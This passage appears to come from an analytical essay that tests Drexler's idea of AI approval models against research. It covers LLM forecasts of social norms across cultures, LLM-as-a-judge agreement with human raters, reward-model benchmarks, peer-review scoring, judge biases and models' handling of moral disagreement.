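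These scenarios come from a list of GPT-4.5's ten worst errors. The other three models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases, compared with the 15 expected by chance. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini).

The models' errors may overlap slightly less than these correlations suggest, because the researchers compared every model with the same human averages. If 40 raters happened to be unusually tolerant of spitting in the park, all four models would appear too strict about it. With a standard error of 0.32 points and model errors of the size reported, such chance variation among raters would alone produce a correlation of roughly 0.1, so most of the overlap must come from the models.

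### Polling several models

In the table, averaging the four models' forecasts nearly cancels the error in GPT-4.5's strange forecast about waving, because the other three models don't share it. But the average is still off by more than two points on mumbling and kissing.

A formula gives the general result. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, as a share of one forecaster's error, is

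√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The correlations between the four models' errors average 0.49. The formula then gives 0.79, so polling all four reduces the error by about 21%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Adding more models of the same kind helps less and less, and even a thousand would leave 70% of the original error, because the formula approaches the square root of 0.49.

The group found that pooling models' estimates of the 555 averages improved accuracy only a little, while pooling people's estimates improved it dramatically. Individual people were much less accurate than the models, but their mistakes differed from one another's and from the models'. Combining people's estimates with the models' gave the best results.

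Studies of other tasks also find that models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, consulting all three models instead of one would reduce the error by only 8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of that gap must come from including weaker models in the vote. But voting also can't correct errors that most models share, and when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

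*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to make the same mistakes. More accurate models also had more highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so using better models may not solve the problem. Anyone assembling a panel of models should therefore look for ones that make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a system that learned how much weight to give each of 15 models. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and a model's own accuracy made almost no difference to its weight.

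Drexler proposes that a system should ask a human when it is unsure. The system could use agreement among several models to measure its confidence, but shared errors also make this method unreliable. For example, all four models forecast a rating below 2 for mumbling at the movies, so the system would not ask a human about it. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2026) reports that 20 of 21 models judged it bad to refuse help to a person in good standing. Most people would probably agree, but agreement among 20 models is much weaker evidence of that than agreement among 20 people.

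### Other countries and newer models

The American study used models that are now more than a year old. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5 again and three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 90 societies, 25,422 people had rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The models predicted each society's average rating of each scenario.

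Within a typical society, the forecasts still correlated strongly with the ratings, with an average r of 0.83 to 0.87. Relative to the width of the scale, though, the errors were larger than in the American study. GPT-5's MAE was 0.87 points, about 17% of the scale, compared with 0.81 points, or 9%, in the American study. Its average error in Western societies was almost as large, so unfamiliar cultures are not the main reason. The scenarios were different, and the samples were largely students.

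The models also lost most of their lead over individual respondents. GPT-5 was closer to the average than 55% of a typical society's respondents, GPT-5.4 than 46%, Gemini than 58% and Claude than 82%. In individual societies, the share ranged from 2% to 99%. As in the first American study, respondents gave their own views, so the comparison again favoured the models. If respondents disagreed as much as the Americans did, relative to the width of the scale, a typical one would be about 0.9 points from the average, about as far as GPT-5. The models therefore do not consistently outperform nearly everyone.

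Much of the error probably came from exaggeration. Within a society, GPT-5's forecasts varied 1.58 times as much as the human averages, and Claude's varied 1.33 times as much. GPT-5 had an r of 0.86, so the best straight-line correction would shrink each forecast's distance from the model's average to about 54% of its original size (0.86 / 1.58). The exaggeration also supports the simpler explanation of GPT-5's American results, which combined a high correlation with a fairly large MAE.

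By contrast, the models understated the differences between societies. Their forecasts varied less than half as much from one society to another as the survey averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average r of 0.23 to 0.33. A model can do this badly and still score well within each society, because much of what makes a behaviour acceptable is the same nearly everywhere. For example, laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral in most countries, so a forecaster could usually get that right without knowing the country.

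GPT-5 predicted differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. Its correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, the weak results reflect gaps in the written record, which would be evidence against Drexler's first premise. But the models may also contain information that the prompts failed to bring out. Prompting in the local language raised the average correlation slightly for all four models, although it didn't always improve their forecasts of differences between societies.

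A system that doesn't specify a society may default to the model's version of American norms. When the researchers left out the country's name, three models' ratings were closest to their own forecasts for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its forecasts for Australia. These ratings were not especially close to the ones Americans actually gave.

The models also predicted change poorly. Harding and colleagues had objected that a model captures average opinion over some past period. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with an earlier survey of 26 of the same societies, asking each model for present ratings and for those of twenty years before. Predicting that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini was right for 65%, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. The surveys sampled different people,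 so some of the measured change may not be real. Even so, most of the models showed little ability to identify which everyday norms had loosened.

In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) used written answers instead of ratings. They collected 3,000 social dilemmas from Denmark and compared models' advice with people's. Agreement was higher on concrete matters, such as disputes between neighbours, than on abstract moral questions.

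### How people react to a breach

In the 90-society study, all four models predicted lower ratings than people gave, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. Rai and colleagues found a related severity in judgments about how people react when somebody breaks a norm. Philosophers and social scientists call the rules for such reactions second-order norms, or metanorms. For example, most people think it rude to push into a queue, but they may also think it rude for a stranger at the back to shout about it.

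The 450 scenarios briefly described situations such as a coworker taking credit for another person's work. The researchers asked 871 Americans what observers would and should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and staying away. The observer could be a close friend or relative, an acquaintance or coworker, or a stranger. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

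People's answers depended heavily on the relationship. Doing nothing made up 22% of their answers for close friends and relatives, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Across the same groups, confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8%. The models predicted more punishment and less inaction than people did, and their predictions of whether an observer would act were least accurate for strangers. They predicted gossip and verbal confrontation especially often, and the smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

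The models also got the observers' feelings wrong. When the observer was close to the person at fault, as when a mother is embarrassed by her son's behaviour at a wedding, people expected shame or guilt in about 19% of cases. The models predicted this in 4% to 11% of cases, and in close to none when the observer was an acquaintance or a stranger. They predicted more anger, disgust or contempt, depending on the model.

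The human answers are also predictions, because the study did not measure what observers actually did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others will enforce a norm. If the raters did so too, the models' predictions are even further from actual behaviour than from the survey answers. Some scenarios also had only three raters, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the comparison for any one scenario.

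This bias affects Drexler's model of concern, which was supposed to predict whether people care about a matter at all. A system that predicts confrontation over every small breach will overestimate how much people care, so it will ask unnecessary questions and reject harmless plans. The error depends on who is watching, so lowering all the predictions by the same amount won't correct it. Counting reactions isn't enough either, because a passenger who says nothing about loud music on a train may still disapprove of it. Even a model that predicted inaction perfectly would not necessarily identify what people approve of.

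The models' severity may come partly from the written record, because people write more often about the stranger who shouted at a queue-jumper than about the many who sighed and looked at their phones. Rai and colleagues list this as one possible cause, along with later training that rewards decisive answers and safety policies that encourage open condemnation. All six models had been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Comparing a base model with its chatbot version on the same scenarios, as Cheung and colleagues did with moral dilemmas, would help to show whether the severity comes from what people write or from what developers add.

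## Judgments of quality

People approve and disapprove of work as well as conduct. They find one answer clearer than another, a story dull, or a paper not worth publishing. An AI service that writes or designs things would need to predict such reactions constantly, but it would seldom need to predict what people think of conduct such as stealing a parking space.

Chatbot developers need far more answers evaluated than they can afford to show to people, so they often use a language model instead, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". This provides evidence about Drexler's claim mainly when people can judge the work themselves. Most readers can tell whether a travel article is dull, but those who can't follow a mathematical proof are mostly judging its presentation.

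### The standard test

In the usual experiment, people and a model see the same request with two outputs, and each chooses the better one or calls it a tie. Researchers count how often the model's choice matches a person's and compare this with how often two people's choices match.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments of chatbot answers with people's, a method later studies followed. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected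 from guessing.

These figures leave out ties. The researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% excludes those pairs too. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other because a model can side with the majority every time, as in the footbridge example. If two people agreed 81% of the time, people could have split about 89 to 11 on every pair of answers, and a perfect forecaster of majorities would score 89%. They could also have been unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and the same forecaster would then score only 81%. The highest possible score was therefore between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 was close to it in 2023.

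GPT-4's rate of agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two answers came from chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% when one chatbot was far better. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* found a similar pattern with five annotators per answer.

In that 2026 paper, all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items, and model judges matched the winning label more often when more annotators agreed.

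### Judges since 2023

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. They reused 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons and added two tests: JudgeBench, in which one of the two answers is objectively correct, and RewardBench, in which one is already marked as better. The table shows how often six of the models chose the expected answer. Guessing would give about 50% on each test.

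| Judge | MT-Bench, ties excluded | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 83.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |

Newer models are much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at matching people's choices. The highest MT-Bench score among all 21 judges was 85.1%, about the same as GPT-4's in 2023. Disagreement among people is more likely to have limited this score than the judges' lack of skill, since more skilled judges should have improved on both measures. Newer models may also detect mistakes that the graduate students missed, which would lower their agreement with those students. The judges were asked which answer was better, not which one people would choose,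 so a more accurate judgment could count as a wrong prediction.

Norman and colleagues warn that raw agreement looks too good because some of it would occur by chance. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 84.9%, but its kappa was 0.51. Norman and colleagues' formula shows that chance explains only part of this gap, though they attribute all of it to chance. With three possible answers and chance agreement of one third, 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, close to GPT-4's 66% with ties included. The raw figure probably leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. By the same formula, the 63% agreement between people in 2023 gives a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges' kappas ranged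 from 0.38 to 0.51, so they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

### Reward models

Reward models, the networks that score answers during chatbot training, should test Drexler's claim more directly, because developers train them to predict people's choices. But the best-known tests of reward models mostly measure something other than how well they predict those choices.

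*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,865 requests. Most came with four answers, only one of which was right, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1% across six domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 averaged 76.5%.

These scores have no human ceiling in the usual sense, because the right answers don't depend on what people like. For example, a program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u. Malik and colleagues chose such tests because preferences are subjective. In the domain closest to a judgment of quality, models have to pick a good answer over three that are off-topic or unresponsive, and the best reward model did this correctly 98.4% of the time. This is a useful check, but few people would disagree about which answer is good.

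Another problem with the older RewardBench is that the best models have little room left to improve their scores, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when developers used the models to train chatbots. It introduced an alternative, PPE, part of which uses real people's preferences.

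Scores on that part are much lower. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three older reward models that scored between 60% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. It also reports that annotators agreed only about 63% of the time on a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. By the reasoning applied to MT-Bench, a perfect forecaster of majorities would agree with an individual annotator on that dataset between 63% and 75% of the time. This range isn't the ceiling for PPE, which is a different dataset, but it shows how low the ceiling on a model's score can be.

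Newer benchmarks test whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. The best of 24 reward models in *RMGAP* (2026) chose correctly in 70% of pairs, and in 49% of cases where it had to pick the best of several answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, written criteria describing what the user wanted, and the model agreed with human raters on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These pairs were easy, since people gave the better answers an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. Even so, the contrast suggests that applying known criteria is easier than working out which criteria a person has.

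### Scientific papers

Peer review provides expert judgments of long, difficult works, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared three models with the human reviewers of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. For each paper, the researchers set one reviewer aside, averaged the other reviewers' scores, and measured how far that reviewer's score and each model's score were from the average.

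| Reviewer | Average distance, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% |
| Human reviewer | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.9% |

Claude's lead over the human reviewers is less impressive than it looks. Each reviewer gave a personal opinion, so the comparison favours a model that predicts the average opinion, as in the studies of social norms. A model can also do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that the three models it tested on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions used a narrower part of the scale than people did, which gives some reason to suspect that middling scores contributed to Claude's lead.

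A model can't achieve a high correlation with human scores by giving every paper a middling score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports correlations between models' scores and the average human score on 50 ICLR papers. One model reached 0.62, while another was at −0.01, so its scores were no use for predicting people's. The choice of model therefore matters far more here than on MT-Bench.

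Models can also predict which papers a conference accepts, though not very well. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude's scores had an AUC of 0.71, where chance is 0.5. In the study of 300 submissions, none of the three models reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and the smaller group chosen for talks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because conference organisers see the human ratings when deciding, so the ratings and decisions should partly match whatever the papers' quality.

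Some models are also too generous. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models gave 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 an average score of 6.86, while people gave them 5.70. Subtracting about 1.2 points would correct the average. In the study of ICLR 2026 submissions, Gemini was still generally more favourable than people. The OpenAI model and Claude were close to people on rejected papers and posters but too harsh on papers chosen for talks, so the same correction would make these two models' scores for the talk papers worse.

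Human scores are an unreliable target. An experiment at the NeurIPS conference showed that whether a paper is accepted can depend heavily on which reviewers it gets. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found limited agreement among reviewers. It also cites an experiment in which knowing who wrote a paper affected reviewers' recommendations. A model given only the manuscript can't predict the effect of a well-known author's name.

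Experts also compared shorter research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of 100 samples, with a kappa of 0.44. A majority vote of three models agreed with the experts on 69.2%, but with so few samples the difference could be due to chance.

### Stories, essays and arguments

For fiction, a forecast has to specify whose approval it predicts, because experts and ordinary readers often disagree. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons of human and AI writing. Porter and Machery (2024) found that ordinary readers often preferred AI-generated texts even to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) found that literary experts preferred professional writers' stories to AI stories. The writers and texts also differed between these studies,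 so the readers' expertise may not explain all of the difference in preferences.

*The Reader is the Metric* grouped readers by which features of a text predicted their ratings. One group, mostly ordinary readers, valued readability, complex sentences and a varied vocabulary. A model that learned this group's taste could predict most readers' ratings but still be a poor guide to what a literary editor would buy.

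*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had 28 expert writers and 131 other readers compare human and AI excerpts with the same content, a design that separates the effect of the readers from that of the texts. If researchers pooled all 159 people, ordinary readers would make up 82% of the sample, and a forecast of the majority's choice could be right even if every expert disagreed. Asking a model to forecast each group's choices separately would show whether it can tell their tastes apart. The comparison of chatbots' verdicts with one group's ratings can't show this. In an earlier study by Chhun and colleagues (2024), a language model rated AI stories about level with those of average writers, but no expert or lay panel judged the same comparison, so we can't tell from this result whose taste the model shared.

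Readers can agree about broad differences in quality but disagree about finer ones. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models. All three gave every model an average score 9 to 31 points higher than the students' average. But they ranked the models differently, and they agreed less about creativity than about total scores. A forecaster could easily learn that these readers would prefer the models' essays, but would find it much harder to predict which model's essays they would like best.

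Persuasiveness is even more subjective. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two people agreed only 56% of the time, barely more than chance. The model matched the majority on 72% of the pairs of arguments. Because a majority's judgment is more stable than one person's, it is fairer to compare the model's score with the average share of people who sided with the majority, which was 65%. The model still did better, so it had learned something about what most people find persuasive, even though individuals' judgments were nearly unpredictable.

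### Order, length, formatting and authorship

Systematic biases in a model's judgments make it worse at predicting human approval only if people don't share those biases. If readers prefer longer answers, for example, a good forecaster should predict that preference.

Researchers test for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of them, GPT-3.5 on 46% and an early Claude model on 24%. When their verdicts were inconsistent, the models usually favoured the first answer.

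Length is harder to test, because longer answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made them longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better, and pairs that presented the same content once in plain prose and once with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

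The table combines Soumik's results with Norman and colleagues' measure of position bias for the same five models. The order column shows how far one position's share of choices was from 50%, so 0.125 means a 62.5 to 37.5 split. The other columns show the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the alternative, and can range from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Order | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
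|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in some recent models. It was 0.004 in Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 in GPT-5.4 and 0.094 in DeepSeek V3.2. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to judge as ties. Order matters more when the choice is difficult. Swapping the answers reversed 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on the harder JudgeBench.

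The remedy for position bias is to ask the model twice, with the order reversed the second time, and either average the two verdicts or call a tie if they conflict. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) still does this for every pair of websites its models compare. Asking twice in the same order doesn't help. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, at 0.192, yet it almost always gave the same verdict when the order stayed the same.

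Studies conflict on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between verdicts and differences in length for every judge, including the Gemini and Llama models that strongly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test. Soumik's test is better evidence about bias because he tried to hold quality constant, whereas their measure mixes the effects of length and quality. However, his test used only 50 pairs, and a judge may treat padding differently in ordinary answers. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges preferred the longer version at least 88% of the time. A blanket penalty for length would therefore remove some correct judgments along with the biased ones.

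Formatting had the largest effect in most of these models, and Soumik checked whether people shared the preference. On 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs, while GPT-4o was close to the annotators, at 53%. Two people are too few to show how readers in general feel about bullet points, but the gap is large. Confident wording may have a similar effect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone, even in wrong answers, among the known biases of model judges, but describes the size of the effect only as "variable". It recommends scoring answers against explicit criteria.

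A judge may also favour its own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but they had too little data to establish a bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They counted how often each model chose its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models.

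Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answer in 57% of pairs, against a baseline of 34%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. A correction that lowered every model's rating of its own answers would therefore make Claude's bias worse.

The baseline averages over other models' answers in both roles, so it mainly measures how often a judge makes a consistent choice. Yang and colleagues' claim that it removes general preferences for a style therefore isn't quite right. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them would still appear to favour itself. This matters little for forecasting, because people may not share a judge's preference for a style or for its own answers. Making the judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then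 taking the majority, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased models. Using a judge from a different model family is another remedy, although that judge may have its own preferences.

Combining corrections can improve agreement with people. Soumik had judges reason step by step, score five criteria and repeat the comparison in reverse order. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0% with ties included. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the improvement may come from extra ties, because the method records a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict, and people also called many pairs ties.

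Adding more model judges helps less than adding human data. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot answers, found that a vote among eight prompted models was less accurate than one small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences. The prompted models made too many of the same errors for voting to remove them. This result favours Drexler's plan to keep collecting people's reactions where the model is wrong, rather than adding more model judges.

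### Harder to predict or harder to agree on

The correlation of 0.62 with reviewers' scores is far lower than the 0.95 that GPT-3.5 achieved on moral judgments. This may be partly because papers submitted to a conference are much more alike than the moral scenarios, which ranged from rescues to serious wrongs. Each paper also has only a few reviewers, usually fewer than the number of people who rated each scenario.

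The number of reviewers alone can make a large difference. Suppose that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3. The reliability of the average of n reviewers, meaning the share of its variance that reflects a stable difference between papers, is

0.3n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

For four reviewers, this gives a reliability of 0.63. Even a perfect forecast of an unlimited panel's average would correlate with the four reviewers' average at only the square root of 0.63, or about 0.79. For 40 reviewers, the limit rises to 0.97. A model with a correlation of 0.62 against four reviewers would correlate at about 0.78 with an unlimited panel. That is still below 0.95, but the correction removes much of the apparent gap.

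Models also do well when people have a clear rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judged whether chatbot responses broke specific rules. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Lower agreement between people therefore explains much of the models' weaker performance on quality, especially for chatbot answers, where models' agreement with people has stayed close to people's agreement with each other.

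Disagreement among people doesn't explain all of the models' errors. The preference for formatting would remain even if people agreed more, and a model whose scores don't correlate with reviewers' scores is missing information that another model found in the same papers. Quality may also depend on features that people recognise but can't easily describe. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 317 million real judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on stories, book deals, prizes and decisions on papers.

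Researchers compared three ways of predicting judgments of quality. The first used only features that a program could check, such as length. The second added criteria that a language model could apply from a written description, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third used a model trained directly on the texts and the judgments. In code, maths, journalism and law, the written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the researchers could predict. In the harder domains, which included creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The criteria tended to capture less where more people took part in the judgment.

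The trained model may have learned to recognize something other than quality, such as a popular genre, although the researchers tried to remove such influences. If the gap is real, a model that scores a story against a list of criteria will miss part of what readers like about it. Spangher and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in such judgments. But their results support Drexler's preference for learning from examples over writing rules, because the model trained on people's choices predicted things that no list of criteria captured.

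## Disagreement, culture and politics

Two acts can have the same average rating even if people disagree about only one of them. On a scale from 1 (entirely unacceptable) to 9 (entirely acceptable), everyone might rate the first act 5, while half rate the second 1 and half rate it 9. A system can reasonably go ahead with the first, which nobody minds much, but it should consult people about the second or look for another plan. Drexler wanted approval models to represent such differences. A model could fail to do so even if it predicted average ratings of American social norms very accurately.

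Real judgments can be almost as divided. In one scenario from *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a company can save the rest of its staff by handing one employee over to smugglers. On a scale from 1 to 7, 29.7% of participants gave this the lowest rating, while 33% gave it a 5 or more. ChatGPT rated it 2 and Claude Sonnet rated it 3. Sonnet's rating was fairly close to the human average of about 3.4, though only about 12% of participants chose 3. The average also doesn't reflect the difference between groups, as 40.3% of the Persian group chose the lowest rating, compared with 20.3% of the English group.

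### The pluralistic moral gap

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce the distribution of people's moral judgments. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole and kept all the commenters' verdicts, whereas earlier studies had usually kept only the majority verdict. To make it harder for models to recall the forum's verdicts, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

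The researchers asked ten models whether the behaviour in each dilemma was acceptable, putting the question to each model as many times as there were human verdicts. They measured distance as the absolute difference between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of answers in which the model did. If 18 of 32 commenters accept the behaviour (56%) and the model accepts it in 30 of 32 answers (94%), the distance is about 38 percentage points.

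The GPT models had an average distance of 25 points and the Claude models 28. Drawing answers from a panel of all the models reduced the distance to 22. The models matched people well when more than 90% of commenters agreed, but the distance grew steadily as agreement fell. On the most disputed dilemmas it was about 34 points for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

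Much of this pattern follows from giving the same verdict on a dilemma every time. A model that always sided with the majority would be 5 points off when 95% of commenters agreed and 45 points off when 55% did. Because the dilemmas were spread evenly across the levels of agreement, its average distance would be about 25 points, the same as the GPT models'. A program that answered "50%" to every dilemma would also average about 25 points, so the overall average can't distinguish between the two. They would differ in the breakdown by level of agreement, which suggests that the GPT models were closer to always siding with the majority.

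The distance also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. GPT-4o-mini's distance was 34 points at a temperature of 0 and 25 at a temperature of 1. The model had the same information both times, so the measure partly reflects how much its answers vary.

The models also gave a narrower set of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used a classifier to extract moral values from the explanations that accompanied the verdicts, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing is unsurprising, because the comparison is between many commenters and a few models.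 But the difference matters to someone deciding what to do, because a reply that considers only autonomy may leave out the reason many of their relatives will be angry.

### Giving models people's values

Russo and colleagues then tried to make the models' answers more varied using a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, they estimated how often people mention each of the 60 values, and combined this with the frequencies across all topics so that a topic with unusual comments would not depart too far from the rest. Before each answer, they drew a profile from the resulting distribution, typically a few values with weights, and told the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind. One profile might give most weight to honesty and the next to family harmony, so the verdicts could differ.

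The method reduced the average distance from 22 points to 8. The reported improvement of 64.3% is this reduction as a share of the original distance, not the share of predictions that were correct. On the most disputed dilemmas, the distance fell from 31 points to 5. Profiles based on the broader categories of moral foundations theory gave no improvement, so the detail in the 60 values seems to matter.

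The 5-point result is hard to take at face value. A program that answered "50%" every time would also be about 5 points off on dilemmas where between 50% and 60% of commenters agreed. A method that draws 32 separate yes-or-no answers to such a dilemma will be about 7 points off on average by chance, even if each answer has exactly the right probability. The error should therefore have been slightly larger than 5 points, unless the most disputed dilemmas had many more comments than the others or the researchers averaged some answers in a way their formula doesn't include. The overall 8-point error is more impressive, because a program that always answered "50%" would be far off whenever people largely agreed.

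The profiles also came from comments in the same dataset the researchers used for the test. They describe topics rather than individual dilemmas, so they don't directly reveal the answers, but a fairer test would build profiles from some dilemmas and score the method on others. The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings, which may have lost details that divided people. The commenters also chose to judge strangers on Reddit, so their disagreements may not resemble those of the wider public.

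*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern outside this forum. It compared 25 models with about ten annotators per scenario on choices such as whether to respond to someone with empathy or detachment. When the annotators disagreed, all the models were more consistent than the annotators.

### Asking for the spread

Russo and colleagues asked models for their own verdicts and treated the variation between answers as a forecast of human disagreement. This is an odd way to get a forecast, because a model that always gives the more popular verdict will seem to predict that everyone shares it. It would be more direct to ask the model what percentage of people would give each verdict.

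Danica Dillion, who led the study that found a correlation of 0.95 on moral scenarios, has since tested this more direct approach. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 people, representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, rate 144 short scenarios on a scale from −4 to +4. They then compared several ways of getting a distribution of ratings from a model. One was to ask for a single rating 500 times. Another was to ask what share of participants would choose each of the nine ratings. A third was to ask for the mean and standard deviation, then use them to calculate a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale.

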